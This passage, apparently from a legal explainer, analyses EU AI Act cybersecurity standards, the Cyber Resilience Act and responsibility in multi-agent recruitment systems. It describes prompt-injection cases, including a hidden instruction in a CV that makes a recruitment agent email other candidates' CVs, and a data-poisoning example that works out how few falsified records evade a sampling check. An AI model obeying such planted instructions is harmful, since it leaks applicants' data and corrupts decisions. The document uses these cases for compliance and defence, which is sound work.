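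prEN 18282 excludes conventional cybersecurity, which leaves a large gap. The AI Act covers attacks such as the theft of a bank administrator's password in the earlier example, but the draft standard does not. The draft also has no normative references, so a provider can comply with it without applying any other standard. A provider could therefore follow the whole procedure but breach Article 15(5) by leaving its server badly protected. The presumption of conformity would probably not extend to the server. The Cyber Resilience Act, discussed in the next section, covers much of what the draft leaves out.

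### A poisoned credit-scoring dataset

The following example is fictional and does not come from the draft, which may demand more or less at each step.

A firm trains credit-scoring software on a loan broker's records of 40,000 past loans, one in ten of which ended in default. The software estimates the default rate in each town and refuses applicants from any town where the rate is above 12%. Real software would use many more factors. One town has 400 loans in the data, 40 of which defaulted. An employee of the broker, who earns a higher commission from a more expensive lender, changes 80 of the town's records from "repaid" to "defaulted". This raises the town's recorded default rate to 30%, so the software refuses every applicant who lives there, and the employee sends them to the more expensive lender.

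An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this. If the test data also come from the broker, they contain the same false records, and the refusals look justified.

The first four steps of the procedure might go as follows:

1. **Circumstances.** The firm records that a bank uses the software for consumer loans, that the training data are an asset to protect, and that the broker sends new records every month.
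2. **Vulnerabilities.** It finds that nobody compares the broker's records with the lenders' own payment records.
3. **Threats.** It identifies people who can edit the broker's files and would profit from changing who gets a loan.
4. **Risks.** It estimates how likely such an attack is and how much harm it would do. If 200 people from the town apply in a year, about 180 of those refused would have repaid. The firm then decides whether the risk is acceptable, as part of its wider risk management under Article 9.

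The draft leaves some doubt about whose harm counts in the fourth step. It defines "risk" as the Act does, by the probability and severity of harm, but a note to its definition of "cybersecurity risk for AI systems" refers to harm "to an organization". The bank might call the risk minor because it loses only the profit on some small loans. Most of the harm falls on the 180 people who have to pay more to borrow.

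The introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the drafters probably did not mean to exclude applicants. But the Commission has objected to how ISO/IEC 42001 uses "risk", and it could object to this note for the same reason.

### Five attacks and five kinds of measure

The longest part of the draft covers how to choose measures. For each of the five classes in Article 15(5), from data poisoning to model flaws, it has separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, which makes 25 combinations.

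Both lists come from the Act. They were already in the original proposal for the standard, which is on the website of the British standards body BSI and drew on the March 2024 text of the Act and a 2022 draft of the Commission's request. According to the page numbers in the iTeh Standards sample, the 25 combinations fill about 11 pages, or less than half a page each. That leaves little room for instructions suited to particular kinds of system.

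The sample defines only two of the five kinds of measure. Detection means identifying an attack or attempted attack. Control means limiting the consequences over time, so the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. The other three have their ordinary meanings in the table below.

| Kind of measure | What the credit-scoring firm might do |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Get repayment records directly from the lenders, so that the broker cannot edit them |
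| Detect | Check a sample of the records marked "defaulted" against the lenders' payment records |
| Respond | Suspend automatic refusals in the town and warn the bank |
| Resolve | Correct the records, retrain the software and ask the bank to reconsider the people it refused |
| Control | Limit how far one supplier's records can change the estimate for a town |

The detection measure is more likely to catch a large attack than a small one. After the broker's employee changes 80 records, the data contain 4,080 loans marked "defaulted". If the firm checks 200 of them at random, it has a 98% chance of finding at least one false record.

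But the employee needs to change only nine records. That gives the town 49 defaults in 400 loans, or 12.25%, just above the cut-off. The same check would then find a false record only 37% of the time. The town would not look suspicious either, because chance alone would produce at least 49 defaults in about 8% of towns with 400 loans and a true default rate of 10%. The firm would have to check more than 1,100 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the nine.

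### Tests and documents

The draft lists tests for resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model or algorithm. It also lists composite tests and red-team tests. In red-team tests, people attack a system with its owner's permission. Other headings cover which events in a system's life call for testing, what the attacker is assumed to know in an adversarial attack, and the acceptance criteria.

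To test resistance to poisoning, the credit-scoring firm could falsify records in a copy of its data, run its usual checks, retrain the software and count the people it wrongly refuses. If the firm tried this only with 80 false records, it would conclude that its check works well, but a red team with the broker's level of access might discover that nine are enough to poison the software. The firm should repeat the test when something relevant changes, for example when it starts buying records from a second broker.

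The provider must document the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and the relevant instructions for use. In this example, the firm should record both detection rates, 98% and 37%, and the attack size for each. In the instructions, the firm could ask the bank to report any sudden rise in refusals from one town.

### "Objective criteria" and alternative measures

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. But a provider can replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another one, and the provider writes the justification itself. The sample does not explain whether expense alone can make a technique unattainable.

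Some flexibility is necessary because a lender, for instance, might refuse to share its payment records, and the firm then could not compare them with the broker's. A fixed list of techniques would also go out of date quickly.

The two provisions are compatible if the criteria apply to the result rather than the technique. The standard could require a provider to detect an attack of a certain size 95% of the time, by any method. Checking 200 records would meet that criterion for an attack on 80 records but not for one on nine. The criterion would be objective only if the standard also set the attack size to test, or at least how to work it out. If the provider can choose the size, it can choose one that its existing check will detect.

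The clause on acceptance criteria is short, since its heading shares a page with four others. The requirements for individual measures may contain further criteria. If they do not, the draft, like prEN 18228, may leave more room for arbitrary choices than the Commission's checklist allows.

### Prompt injection and generative models

The draft defines two forms of prompt injection, which is not one of the five classes in Article 15(5). In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives instructions straight to the system. An applicant might type "give me the highest score" into a recruitment chatbot. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in data that the system processes later. An applicant might hide the same sentence in white text in a CV, which a recruiter then uploads.

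These attacks do not clearly belong to any one of the 25 combinations. A paragraph of instructions does not really match the "small perturbation" that the draft expects of an adversarial example. Indirect prompt injection can also overlap with data poisoning, which in the draft includes tampering with retrieved data. If a recruitment tool looks up an employer's website and finds planted instructions, the attack fits both definitions, and the provider may have to consider two sets of measures and tests.

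The draft also has a clause on threats related to generative AI models, including large language models. It starts on page 35 and is about a page long at most. Unlike the five classes of attack, it has no separate headings for prevention, detection and so on. That is very little for the type of model behind many new recruitment tools, although the rest of the draft applies to those tools too.

### Do the standards cover agents?

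An AI agent plans, calls external tools and carries out several steps towards a goal with little human involvement. No heading in the draft mentions agents, and the published definitions, which run roughly from A to O, do not include one for an agent.

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, predicted before this draft appeared that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) presents its analysis of how the Act's rules for models and its rules for systems both apply to agents. The organisation's criticism is that the detailed documents contain too little guidance on what providers should do.

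*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) quotes that prediction but also gives the drafters' case for technology-neutral rules. The Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture, so that legislators do not have to revise its definitions each time the technology changes. An agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system. The European Commission more cautiously describes agents as "typically" AI systems on its AI Act help desk, because people use the word "agent" for many different things and the law does not define it.

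The draft may also cover topics that its headings don't mention. Nannini and colleagues, who worked from drafts dated January 2026, report that the cybersecurity draft flagged open-ended code execution as a risk and used an email assistant as an example. The assistant needed permission only to read messages, not to send or delete them. Only someone with the full May draft can check whether these passages are still there.

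The general procedure can cover many attacks on agents. Suppose a recruitment agent reads CVs and sends emails, and an applicant hides an instruction in their CV to send the other candidates' CVs to a stranger. The provider can list the CVs and the email account as assets, the unrestricted right to send messages as a vulnerability, and the applicant as a threat. The provider can then stop the agent from emailing unknown addresses.

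But a provider can only look for types of attack it knows about. Nannini and colleagues concede that the standards only partly address the difficulties specific to agents. Two detailed catalogues of attacks on agents, one of them from the software security group OWASP, came out too late for the drafters to use. The defenders of the standards therefore largely agree with The Future Society, which predicted only that the standards would not "fully" address the risks.

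They disagree about how much this matters. Technology-neutral wording makes more sense in a law that may stay in force for decades than in a standard, which exists to supply the detail and is easier to revise. The draft already departs from neutrality by including a clause on generative models and defining attacks that mainly affect them, and a clause on agents would be no greater a departure.

Such a clause would be most useful for systems with several agents, which can fail even when each agent passes its own tests. The draft defines control measures partly by their ability to reduce the "propagation" of attacks, which could include an attack that spreads from one agent to another. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models acknowledges risks from interactions between agents but gives no guidance on reducing them, as Gardhouse points out in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*.

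### Two other security standards

Providers who cannot wait for prEN 18282 have two finished documents to work with. Neither gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

The first is ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, an international standard published on 14 October 2026. It covers all organisations that develop or use AI. It is guidance, and Nannini and colleagues found no testable requirements in it when they examined it shortly before publication. A provider can use it to look for overlooked threats, but cannot prove compliance with it as it could with a list of requirements. The European drafters adapted some of their definitions, including the one for data poisoning, from an earlier version of ISO/IEC 27090.

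According to *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), by the consultancy IsecT, the standard of that name covers at least a dozen threats, including prompt injection, with about a page on the consequences, detection and mitigation of each. It concentrates on threats that worry the system's owner and largely leaves out insiders. It also excludes attacks by one AI system on another, so it is of limited use for multi-agent systems in which a compromised agent could mislead the others.

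The second is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications. It sets out 13 principles, from staff training to the secure deletion of old models. Most of the principles contain requirements worded with "shall", and a companion ETSI document explains how to assess whether a system meets them. The standard builds on British government guidance, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

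National standards bodies approved EN 304 223, so it is a full European Standard. But ETSI did not write it under the Commission's AI Act request, which went to CEN and CENELEC. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for EN 304 223 lists "None" under "Directives or regulations".

| | prEN 18282 | ISO/IEC 27090 | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Draft | Published in October 2026 | Published in December 2025 |
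| Type | Requirements | Guidance | Baseline requirements |
| Main users | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Developers, operators and those who control the data |
| Presumption of conformity with the AI Act | Only after the Commission cites it | No | No |

EN 304 223 would help in some ways with the poisoned loan records, because it requires checks on data and inputs, and a recovery plan. For public training data, where developers may discover poisoning only after training, if at all, it requires them to document the data's source and how they used it. The broker's records are not public, but the same kind of documentation would help the firm find every record that passed through the broker.

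EN 304 223 contains one useful requirement for agents. If an AI system interacts with other systems, developers and operators must assess the risks of the permissions it has on those systems and grant only those it needs to function. A recruitment agent that only reads applications should therefore have no permission to delete them. IoT Insider reports that ETSI is preparing a further document on generative AI, but the topics announced for it are deepfakes, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright, not agents.

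A provider should not substitute EN 304 223 for the AI Act's requirements. Under the standard, operators should choose controls that fit their "corporate risk tolerance", taking cost into account. A bank might tolerate losing 180 good customers in one town, but under the AI Act the software's provider must also consider the harm to those customers.

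## How the Cyber Resilience Act overlaps with the AI Act

The Cyber Resilience Act contains most of the rules on conventional security that prEN 18282, the draft AI security standard, leaves out. This law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets security requirements for most connected hardware and software sold in the EU, with or without AI. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system that meets those requirements can, under certain conditions, also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act.

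### Who has to do what

The Cyber Resilience Act mainly binds manufacturers, meaning those who develop a product, or have it developed, and market it under their own name, even for free. This is close to the AI Act's definition of a provider, so a firm that sells a recruitment tool will usually be both. Importers and distributors have lighter duties, and people who publish open-source software without making money from it are mostly exempt.

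The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware whose intended or foreseeable use involves a data connection to a device or network. Examples include a phone app and a lift with a networked door camera. The Act excludes medical devices and cars because other EU laws already regulate their security. The mammogram software in earlier examples is a medical device, so its maker cannot use Article 12.

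Manufacturers have two sets of duties:

- **Secure design.** The product must have an "appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". Where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that they apply, more specific requirements follow. The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, and its default settings must be secure. It must control access, protect data and commands from unauthorised changes, and limit the damage from an attack.
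- **Vulnerability handling.** The manufacturer must keep a list of the product's software components, test its security regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide security updates free of charge. It must do this for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter.

A manufacturer that breaches these requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

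### Reporting now, everything else from December 2027

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities in their products that somebody is exploiting, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. When a manufacturer learns of either, it must notify ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a national response team through a single platform. This duty also covers products that were already on the market.

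The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which probably includes susceptibility to prompt injection. Suppose a firm learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that a job applicant hid an instruction in a CV that made the firm's recruitment agent email out other candidates' CVs. The firm would have to send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigating measure becoming available. The firm may never be able to stop the language model from following hidden instructions, but it could stop the agent from emailing unknown addresses, and that would start the 14 days.

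The Cyber Resilience Act's other duties and its Article 12 apply from 11 December 2027. The AI Act's rules for uses such as recruitment start nine days earlier, so a provider cannot rely on Article 12 during those nine days.

The AI Act exempts a type of system already on the market until its design changes significantly. But the Cyber Resilience Act, according to its preamble, applies to each individual product, even one made in series. A lift built in 2028 to a 2026 design therefore has to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements.

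### When an agent counts as a product

Suppose a firm offers its recruitment agent in three forms:

1. **A program that employers install on their own computers.** This is software with a network connection, so the Cyber Resilience Act covers it.
2. **A phone app that sends CVs to the firm's server for ranking.** The law covers both the app and the processing on the server, because the app cannot do its job without the server and the firm developed the server's software.
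3. **A website that recruiters open in a browser.** The law probably does not cover this.

The website is probably outside the Cyber Resilience Act because the law covers remote processing only as part of a product. According to the preamble, websites that do not support a product's functions are not covered, and the NIS2 Directive applies to software delivered as a cloud service. But no article exempts web services by name. One could argue that giving customers access to a website supplies software "for use", which is how the law defines making a product available. If the firm added a browser extension, the extension would be a product, and the law would also cover any of the firm's server functions that the extension needed.

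Article 26 of the Cyber Resilience Act requires the Commission's guidance to address remote processing. The Commission published guidance for manufacturers before the reporting duties began, according to Telecompaper's *EU publishes guidance on new cybersecurity rules for connected devices*. A provider unsure whether its system falls within the Act's scope should consult it.

If the phone app's server passes the CVs to Gemini, Google's processing is probably not part of the firm's product, because the firm neither designed that software nor took responsibility for its design. The firm must still consider the risks of relying on Gemini.

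The Cyber Resilience Act can also be relevant to an agent that is not itself a product. Nannini and colleagues point out that this happens when a coding agent's output goes into a product with digital elements. The manufacturer of that product is then responsible for vulnerabilities in the code, just as it would be for code written by its own staff.

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies only to products that the Act covers. The firm could use it for the installed program but probably not for the website, even if both run the same agent with the same protections. For the website, the firm would have to show directly that the system meets Article 15 of the AI Act.

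### The three conditions in Article 12

Under Article 12(1), a high-risk AI system is "deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets three conditions:

1. The product meets the secure-design requirements.
2. The manufacturer's processes meet the vulnerability-handling requirements.
3. The EU declaration of conformity demonstrates "the achievement of the level of cybersecurity protection required under Article 15".

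All three conditions are necessary. Without the third, Article 12 would mean that any product that satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act automatically satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Article 12 does not affect the accuracy and robustness requirements, and a system that complies with the AI Act does not automatically comply with the Cyber Resilience Act.

The third condition is also odd, because a declaration of conformity can state that an agent resists hidden instructions but can hardly demonstrate it. The declaration is a short formal document in which the manufacturer identifies the product, takes responsibility for it and lists the standards used. Test reports belong in the technical documentation. The sensible solution is for the declaration to state that the system reaches the level of cybersecurity required by Article 15 and to refer to the standards and tests that support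 this. The prescribed form has a space for additional information, and the Commission can add further elements to it.

### Can conventional security be enough?

Suppose the recruitment agent in the reporting example is the installed version, with encrypted connections, strong access controls and fully updated software. The CV with the hidden instruction arrives through the normal upload page, and the agent is allowed to send emails. The attack still succeeds, even though every conventional control works as intended.

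On a generous reading of Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting the first two conditions is essentially enough, and the declaration only has to record the result. The Act's requirements extend beyond conventional attacks. A product must protect data and commands from manipulation that the user has not authorised, which could include a hidden instruction. Under the preamble, manufacturers of high-risk AI systems should also consider data poisoning, adversarial attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights in their security assessment. A manufacturer that has done all this properly has already dealt with the attacks in Article 15 of the AI Act, and Article 12 would achieve little if the manufacturer had to prove this again.

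On a strict reading, the third condition is a separate test, because it would be pointless if meeting the first two were always enough. It also refers to the level of protection in Article 15 of the AI Act, not the level in the Cyber Resilience Act. The preamble supports this reading because it limits the benefit to requirements that the declaration covers.

The strict reading is more convincing, mainly because it gives every condition an effect. But its opponents are right that the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act extend to attacks on AI. The gap is in the standards, because a standard on passwords and updates cannot establish that a system resists poisoning. Encryption, for instance, would not have detected that the loan records in the earlier credit-scoring example were falsified.

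A provider should therefore add evidence about attacks on AI, such as the results of red-team tests that use hidden instructions. Once the Commission cites prEN 18282, the declaration could refer to that standard for attacks on AI and to the Cyber Resilience Act's standards for conventional security. Article 12 would then save the provider some duplicate paperwork without lowering protection.

The first condition is also difficult to meet because a product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. Security researchers know that language models can follow hidden instructions, so a literal reading might keep most agents that read strangers' text off the market. The definition partly solves this problem, because a vulnerability is "exploitable" only if an attacker could use it effectively in practice. For example, if the recruitment agent cannot email unknown addresses,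 an attacker cannot use a hidden instruction to make it do so.

That does not help against a hidden instruction to give the applicant the highest score, since scoring applicants is the agent's job. When a requirement does not suit a type of product, the preamble suggests other measures, such as limiting the product to trusted environments or warning users. A recruitment agent cannot easily be limited to trusted environments because it has to read CVs from strangers, and a warning would not stop it from ranking a dishonest applicant first. Such an agent may therefore struggle to satisfy either law, though no court has yet ruled on these points.

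### Who checks the system

A high-risk AI system that falls under both laws normally goes through the AI Act's assessment procedure rather than the Cyber Resilience Act's. If the AI Act lets a provider assess its own recruitment agent, the provider also checks the agent's cybersecurity itself. If the AI Act requires a notified body, that body can check compliance with both laws, provided it also meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements for notified bodies.

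"Important" and "critical" products, whose failure could endanger many other products or their users, are an exception. Important products are divided into class I, which includes browsers, password managers, operating systems and network management systems, and class II, which includes firewalls. Critical products include smartcards and smart meter gateways. Most other products, such as mobile apps and computer games (European Commission, 2025), belong to the default category, in which manufacturers assess their own products.

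For an important or critical product, the assessment can be split. The following table assumes that the AI Act allows the provider to assess its own system:

| Type of product | Who assesses accuracy and robustness | Who assesses cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Provider | Provider |
| Important, class I, with the relevant standards applied in full | Provider | Provider |
| Important, class I, without them | Provider | Notified body |
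| Important, class II | Provider | Notified body or certification scheme |
| Critical | Provider | Certification scheme if the Commission requires it, otherwise as for class II |

Suppose a company sells AI software that manages an electricity supplier's communications network, and the software is high-risk because it is a safety component of critical infrastructure. The company can assess the software's accuracy and robustness itself. But network management systems are in class I, so a notified body must assess the software's cybersecurity unless the company has fully applied harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable certification scheme.

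Many agents contain a browser, which is a class I product. A product's category depends on its core function, so containing a browser does not by itself subject an agent to the stricter procedure. A recruitment agent that uses a built-in browser to look up employers stays in the default category, but a browser with an added AI assistant remains in class I.

The authorities that supervise high-risk systems under the AI Act also supervise them under the Cyber Resilience Act, so the provider does not have to deal with two regulators over the same vulnerability.

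### The law's own standards

The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act was published on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It sets out general principles for managing a product's security from design to disposal. The standard appears to be EN 40000-1-2, which the consultancy IBF Solutions reports passed its formal vote in early October along with a standard on vocabulary. It gives a presumption of conformity only if it is cited in the Official Journal, and the Commission's announcement does not mention a citation.

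CEN's separate draft on vulnerability handling, *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2026), completed its public enquiry in March. ETSI is writing 17 standards for particular types of product and began the approval process for them this summer, according to Poireault's August report, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (2026).

The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC promised in an April 2025 announcement, *Cyber Resilience Act*, to deliver the standards at least a year before the law applies, which means by 11 December 2026. They are unlikely to meet that deadline for all of the remaining standards.

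None of the standards appears to be specific to AI agents. Nannini and colleagues list the product types covered by ETSI's 17 standards, which include operating systems, browsers, firewalls, routers and connected consumer devices. The closest category in the Cyber Resilience Act is smart home virtual assistants, which are class I products. The provider of a recruitment agent can use the general standards to organise its security work, but will have to look elsewhere for tests of prompt injection.

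### NIS2, DORA and certificates

Three other sets of EU rules affect the security of AI systems:

- **The NIS2 Directive** requires organisations in important sectors, including medium-sized and large cloud providers, to manage their own security risks, so it may apply to a firm whose web-based agent falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act.
- **The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)** requires financial firms to manage their technology risks, including those from suppliers, so a bank must consider the security of the credit-scoring software it buys.
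- **Cybersecurity Act certificates** give a presumption of conformity with the Cyber Resilience Act for the requirements they cover, and Article 42 of the AI Act gives certificates from schemes cited in the Official Journal a similar effect for the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

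## When several agents count as one AI system, and who is responsible

The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents, so an agent falls under the Act only if it fits the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). That definition has six elements. Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to find five candidates for a cashier's job:

1. An AI system is machine-based. The agent is software.
2. It operates with "varying levels of autonomy". This covers both an agent that waits for the recruiter to approve each email and one that sends emails by itself.
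3. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". An agent that remembers earlier vacancies adapts, but because of the word "may", an agent without a memory can qualify too.
4. It has explicit or implicit objectives. Finding five candidates is an explicit one.
5. It infers from its input how to generate outputs. The agent's language model works out from the request and the CVs what to do next, such as searching a database.
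6. Its outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. The agent sends emails and changes calendars.

According to Nannini and colleagues, the sixth element distinguishes agents from models that only produce text. The European Commission's help-desk page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes agents as "typically" AI systems and adds that an agent usually has some form of interface, which is a component of a system, not of a model. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

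Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has described agents as "mainly" having elements of general-purpose AI systems, according to MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*. A general-purpose AI system is built on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes. The description fits an office assistant better than an agent that only ranks job applicants, but both are AI systems, and whether either is high-risk depends on its purpose.

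### A recruitment system with four agents

Suppose a software firm sells a recruitment system to a supermarket chain. In this system, an agent called an orchestrator divides a task and assigns the parts to three other agents. The firm built the orchestrator and one of the three, a ranking agent, on Google's Gemini model, and bought the remaining two from other firms.

| Agent | Maker | Task | Status if sold alone |
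|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The software firm | Assigns work to the other agents | Unclear |
| CV reader | A supplier | Turns each CV into a record of jobs and qualifications | Probably exempt |
| Ranking agent | The software firm | Scores and ranks the candidates | High-risk |
| Email agent | Another supplier | Acknowledges applications and arranges interviews | Probably exempt |

The last column follows the European Commission's draft classification guidelines. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform only certain limited tasks, such as narrow procedural or preparatory ones. The Commission's examples of exempt systems include software that organises the information in CVs, schedules interviews or acknowledges applications. Software that ranks candidates is high-risk. It also cannot use the exemption if it profiles people, which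 means using personal data to evaluate them, such as by predicting how well they will do a job.

If these were four separate systems, only the ranking agent would clearly have to meet Article 15. The software firm would not have to test the CV reader under the Act, even though all the ranking agent's information about the candidates comes from the CV reader.

### The one-system test

The Commission's draft classifies several AI systems as a single system if they form part of a more complex one and their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". The same rule covers agents that coordinate through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A part that would be exempt on its own then loses its exemption. The Commission says the rule is meant to stop providers from avoiding the requirements by splitting a system into harmless-looking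 pieces.

The system is still high-risk if a recruiter makes the final choice from the ranked list. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having it does not exempt a system.

A part can stay outside if it is strictly procedural or preparatory, "genuinely separable", and does not feed outputs that materially influence the decision. The law firm Freshfields describes this as a limited carve-out. In the recruitment system, the test gives these results:

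- The ranking agent is plainly inside.
- The CV reader is inside because its output feeds the ranking. If it overlooks a candidate's forklift licence, the ranking agent will score that candidate too low.
- The orchestrator is inside because it controls which CVs reach the ranking agent.
- The email agent may be outside if it only acknowledges applications, since the firm could remove it without affecting anybody's chances. It is inside if it invites the five highest-ranked candidates without waiting for a recruiter, because it then carries out the selection.

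Another passage in the draft is stricter about the email agent. It denies the exemption to any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whether or not that part influences a decision. Taken literally, this would make an agent that only sends acknowledgements high-risk because it is part of a larger system. This is very unlikely to be the intention, because the carve-out for separable parts would then have no effect for agents. The stricter passage also cites a paragraph on a different subject, which suggests that it needs more editing.

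The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and its consultation closed on 23 July, according to a timeline by the law firm Arendt. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the lawyer Horion calling the test "a particularly helpful signal" as agentic systems spread.

The test formally determines only whether a system is high-risk. But Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, so the natural consequence is that the software firm must test the combined system and declare its accuracy, including any errors that pass from one agent to the next. The bought agents can still be AI systems in their own right, since Article 25(4) expressly covers suppliers of "an AI system" that someone else uses in a high-risk one.

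### An agent that nobody chose in advance

Suppose a candidate has a degree from a Peruvian university that the CV reader does not recognise. The orchestrator searches an online directory, finds an outside agent that offers to check foreign degrees and sends it the details. Nobody at the software firm has heard of this agent. It wrongly replies that the university does not exist, and the candidate falls from 3rd place to 40th.

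The agent's answer materially influenced the ranking, which suggests that the agent was part of the system. However, the Commission's draft refers to components "configured as intended to be used" for a high-risk purpose, and nobody configured this agent for hiring. It might instead be part of the system's environment, like a public register that the system consults.

It makes little difference to the software firm whether the outside agent counts as part of the system. If it does, its mistakes count towards the system's accuracy. If it is part of the environment, Article 15(4) still requires the system to be resilient to errors arising from interaction with other systems. In both cases, the firm designed an orchestrator that can accept an unknown agent's output without checking it.

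Complying is harder because the firm must finish its conformity assessment before it sells the system, and it cannot test an agent that may not exist yet. An orchestrator that adds an agent within seconds also cannot negotiate the written agreement with suppliers that Article 25(4) requires. At most, it can accept standard terms, which are unlikely to give the firm the information it needs.

The simplest solution is to restrict the orchestrator to agents that the firm has tested and signed agreements with. The firm could instead allow unknown agents but not let their answers lower anybody's rank until a recruiter has contacted the university. It could then test how the system handles wrong answers without knowing which agents will give them, but it would still lack the required written agreement if Article 25(4) applies.

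### A general assistant that a deployer turns to hiring

Now suppose the supermarket chain has no recruitment system, only a general office assistant bought for writing reports. A manager uploads 50 CVs and asks the assistant to rank them. The assistant creates one agent to read the CVs and another to score them. Under the one-system test, they count as a single system, even though no person designed the arrangement.

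Responsibility for that system depends on how the vendor presented the assistant. If the vendor consistently excluded recruitment from its intended uses, the chain becomes the provider under Article 25(1), like the bank in the earlier example, and must document, test and assess a product it did not build. Otherwise the assistant was high-risk from the start, so the vendor is the provider and the chain is only a deployer.

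The manager does the same thing in both cases. A vendor can therefore shift a heavy burden onto its customers through careful drafting. Few supermarkets could carry out a conformity assessment. The Commission partly prevents this by disregarding exclusions that the vendor's own marketing contradicts. A vendor would have a stronger case if its assistant also refused to rank job applicants.

The outcome is less clear if the manager acted alone and against the chain's policy. An employee's misuse of the assistant for one afternoon may not amount to the chain modifying its purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should explain when a deployer becomes a provider.

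### Who is responsible for what

In the four-agent recruitment system, the duties fall as follows:

| Who | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Provider of the high-risk system | Meet Article 15 and the other high-risk requirements, and carry out the conformity assessment |
| Makers of the CV reader and the email agent | Suppliers | Agree in writing what information, technical access and help they will give the firm |
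| Supermarket chain | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs |
| Google | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document Gemini for firms that build on it, with further duties if it poses systemic risk |

Suppose the CV reader ignores everything after the second page, so the ranking agent marks down people with long careers. The authority would hold the software firm responsible, because the firm should have tested the reader as part of the whole system. The firm might recover money from the supplier under their contract, but the supplier's mistake would not excuse the firm under the Act. The supermarket chain would also be at fault if the instructions told recruiters to compare the records with the CVs and nobody did.

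A useful agreement with the CV reader's maker would therefore list the formats and languages the reader handles badly, give the firm a test version, and require notice before an update. The open-source exemption in Article 25(4) lists "tools, services, processes, or components" but not complete AI systems, so it is uncertain whether someone who publishes a whole agent for free has to sign such an agreement.

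If the software firm bought the ranking agent as well, that agent's maker would also be the provider of a high-risk system, because ranking candidates is high-risk by itself. Both firms would have to comply with Article 15, the maker for the agent and the software firm for the whole system.

The supermarket chain could also become the provider by rebranding the system or substantially modifying it (a later section covers which changes count as substantial). If it only rebrands the system, the two companies can allocate the obligations differently by contract.

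### What the maker of the model must do

Article 53 of the Act requires makers of general-purpose AI models to document technical information about them, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. This documentation is partly for companies that build systems on the model, so the software firm can use it to learn Gemini's known limitations.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning those that could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate other models. In doing so, it may consider a model's autonomy and use of tools, so the features that make a model suitable for agents can bring it under the stricter rules. Makers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.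 The European Commission's *General FAQ* also lists adequate cybersecurity, which under Article 55 covers both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide written by independent experts, commit to protecting their models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. They must set a security goal that specifies which kinds of attacker they intend to resist, including outsiders and their own staff. A model is exempt from this commitment if a more capable one is already free for anyone to download. The main purpose is thus to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them.

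That purpose differs from Article 15's. Even if nobody ever steals or alters Google's Gemini, the hidden instruction in a CV from the earlier examples could still make an email agent with unrestricted permissions send out other people's applications. Evaluations for systemic risk also do not measure how often the ranking agent overlooks a qualified cashier. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* therefore warns developers that the model provider's compliance work does not cover their own agent.

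A secure model still helps, because the software firm could hardly find a backdoor in Gemini by itself. But the firm cannot use Google's signature on the Code as proof of conformity. European Parliament Research notes that the Code gives no presumption of conformity even for models, and that by October the Commission had not requested any standards for models.

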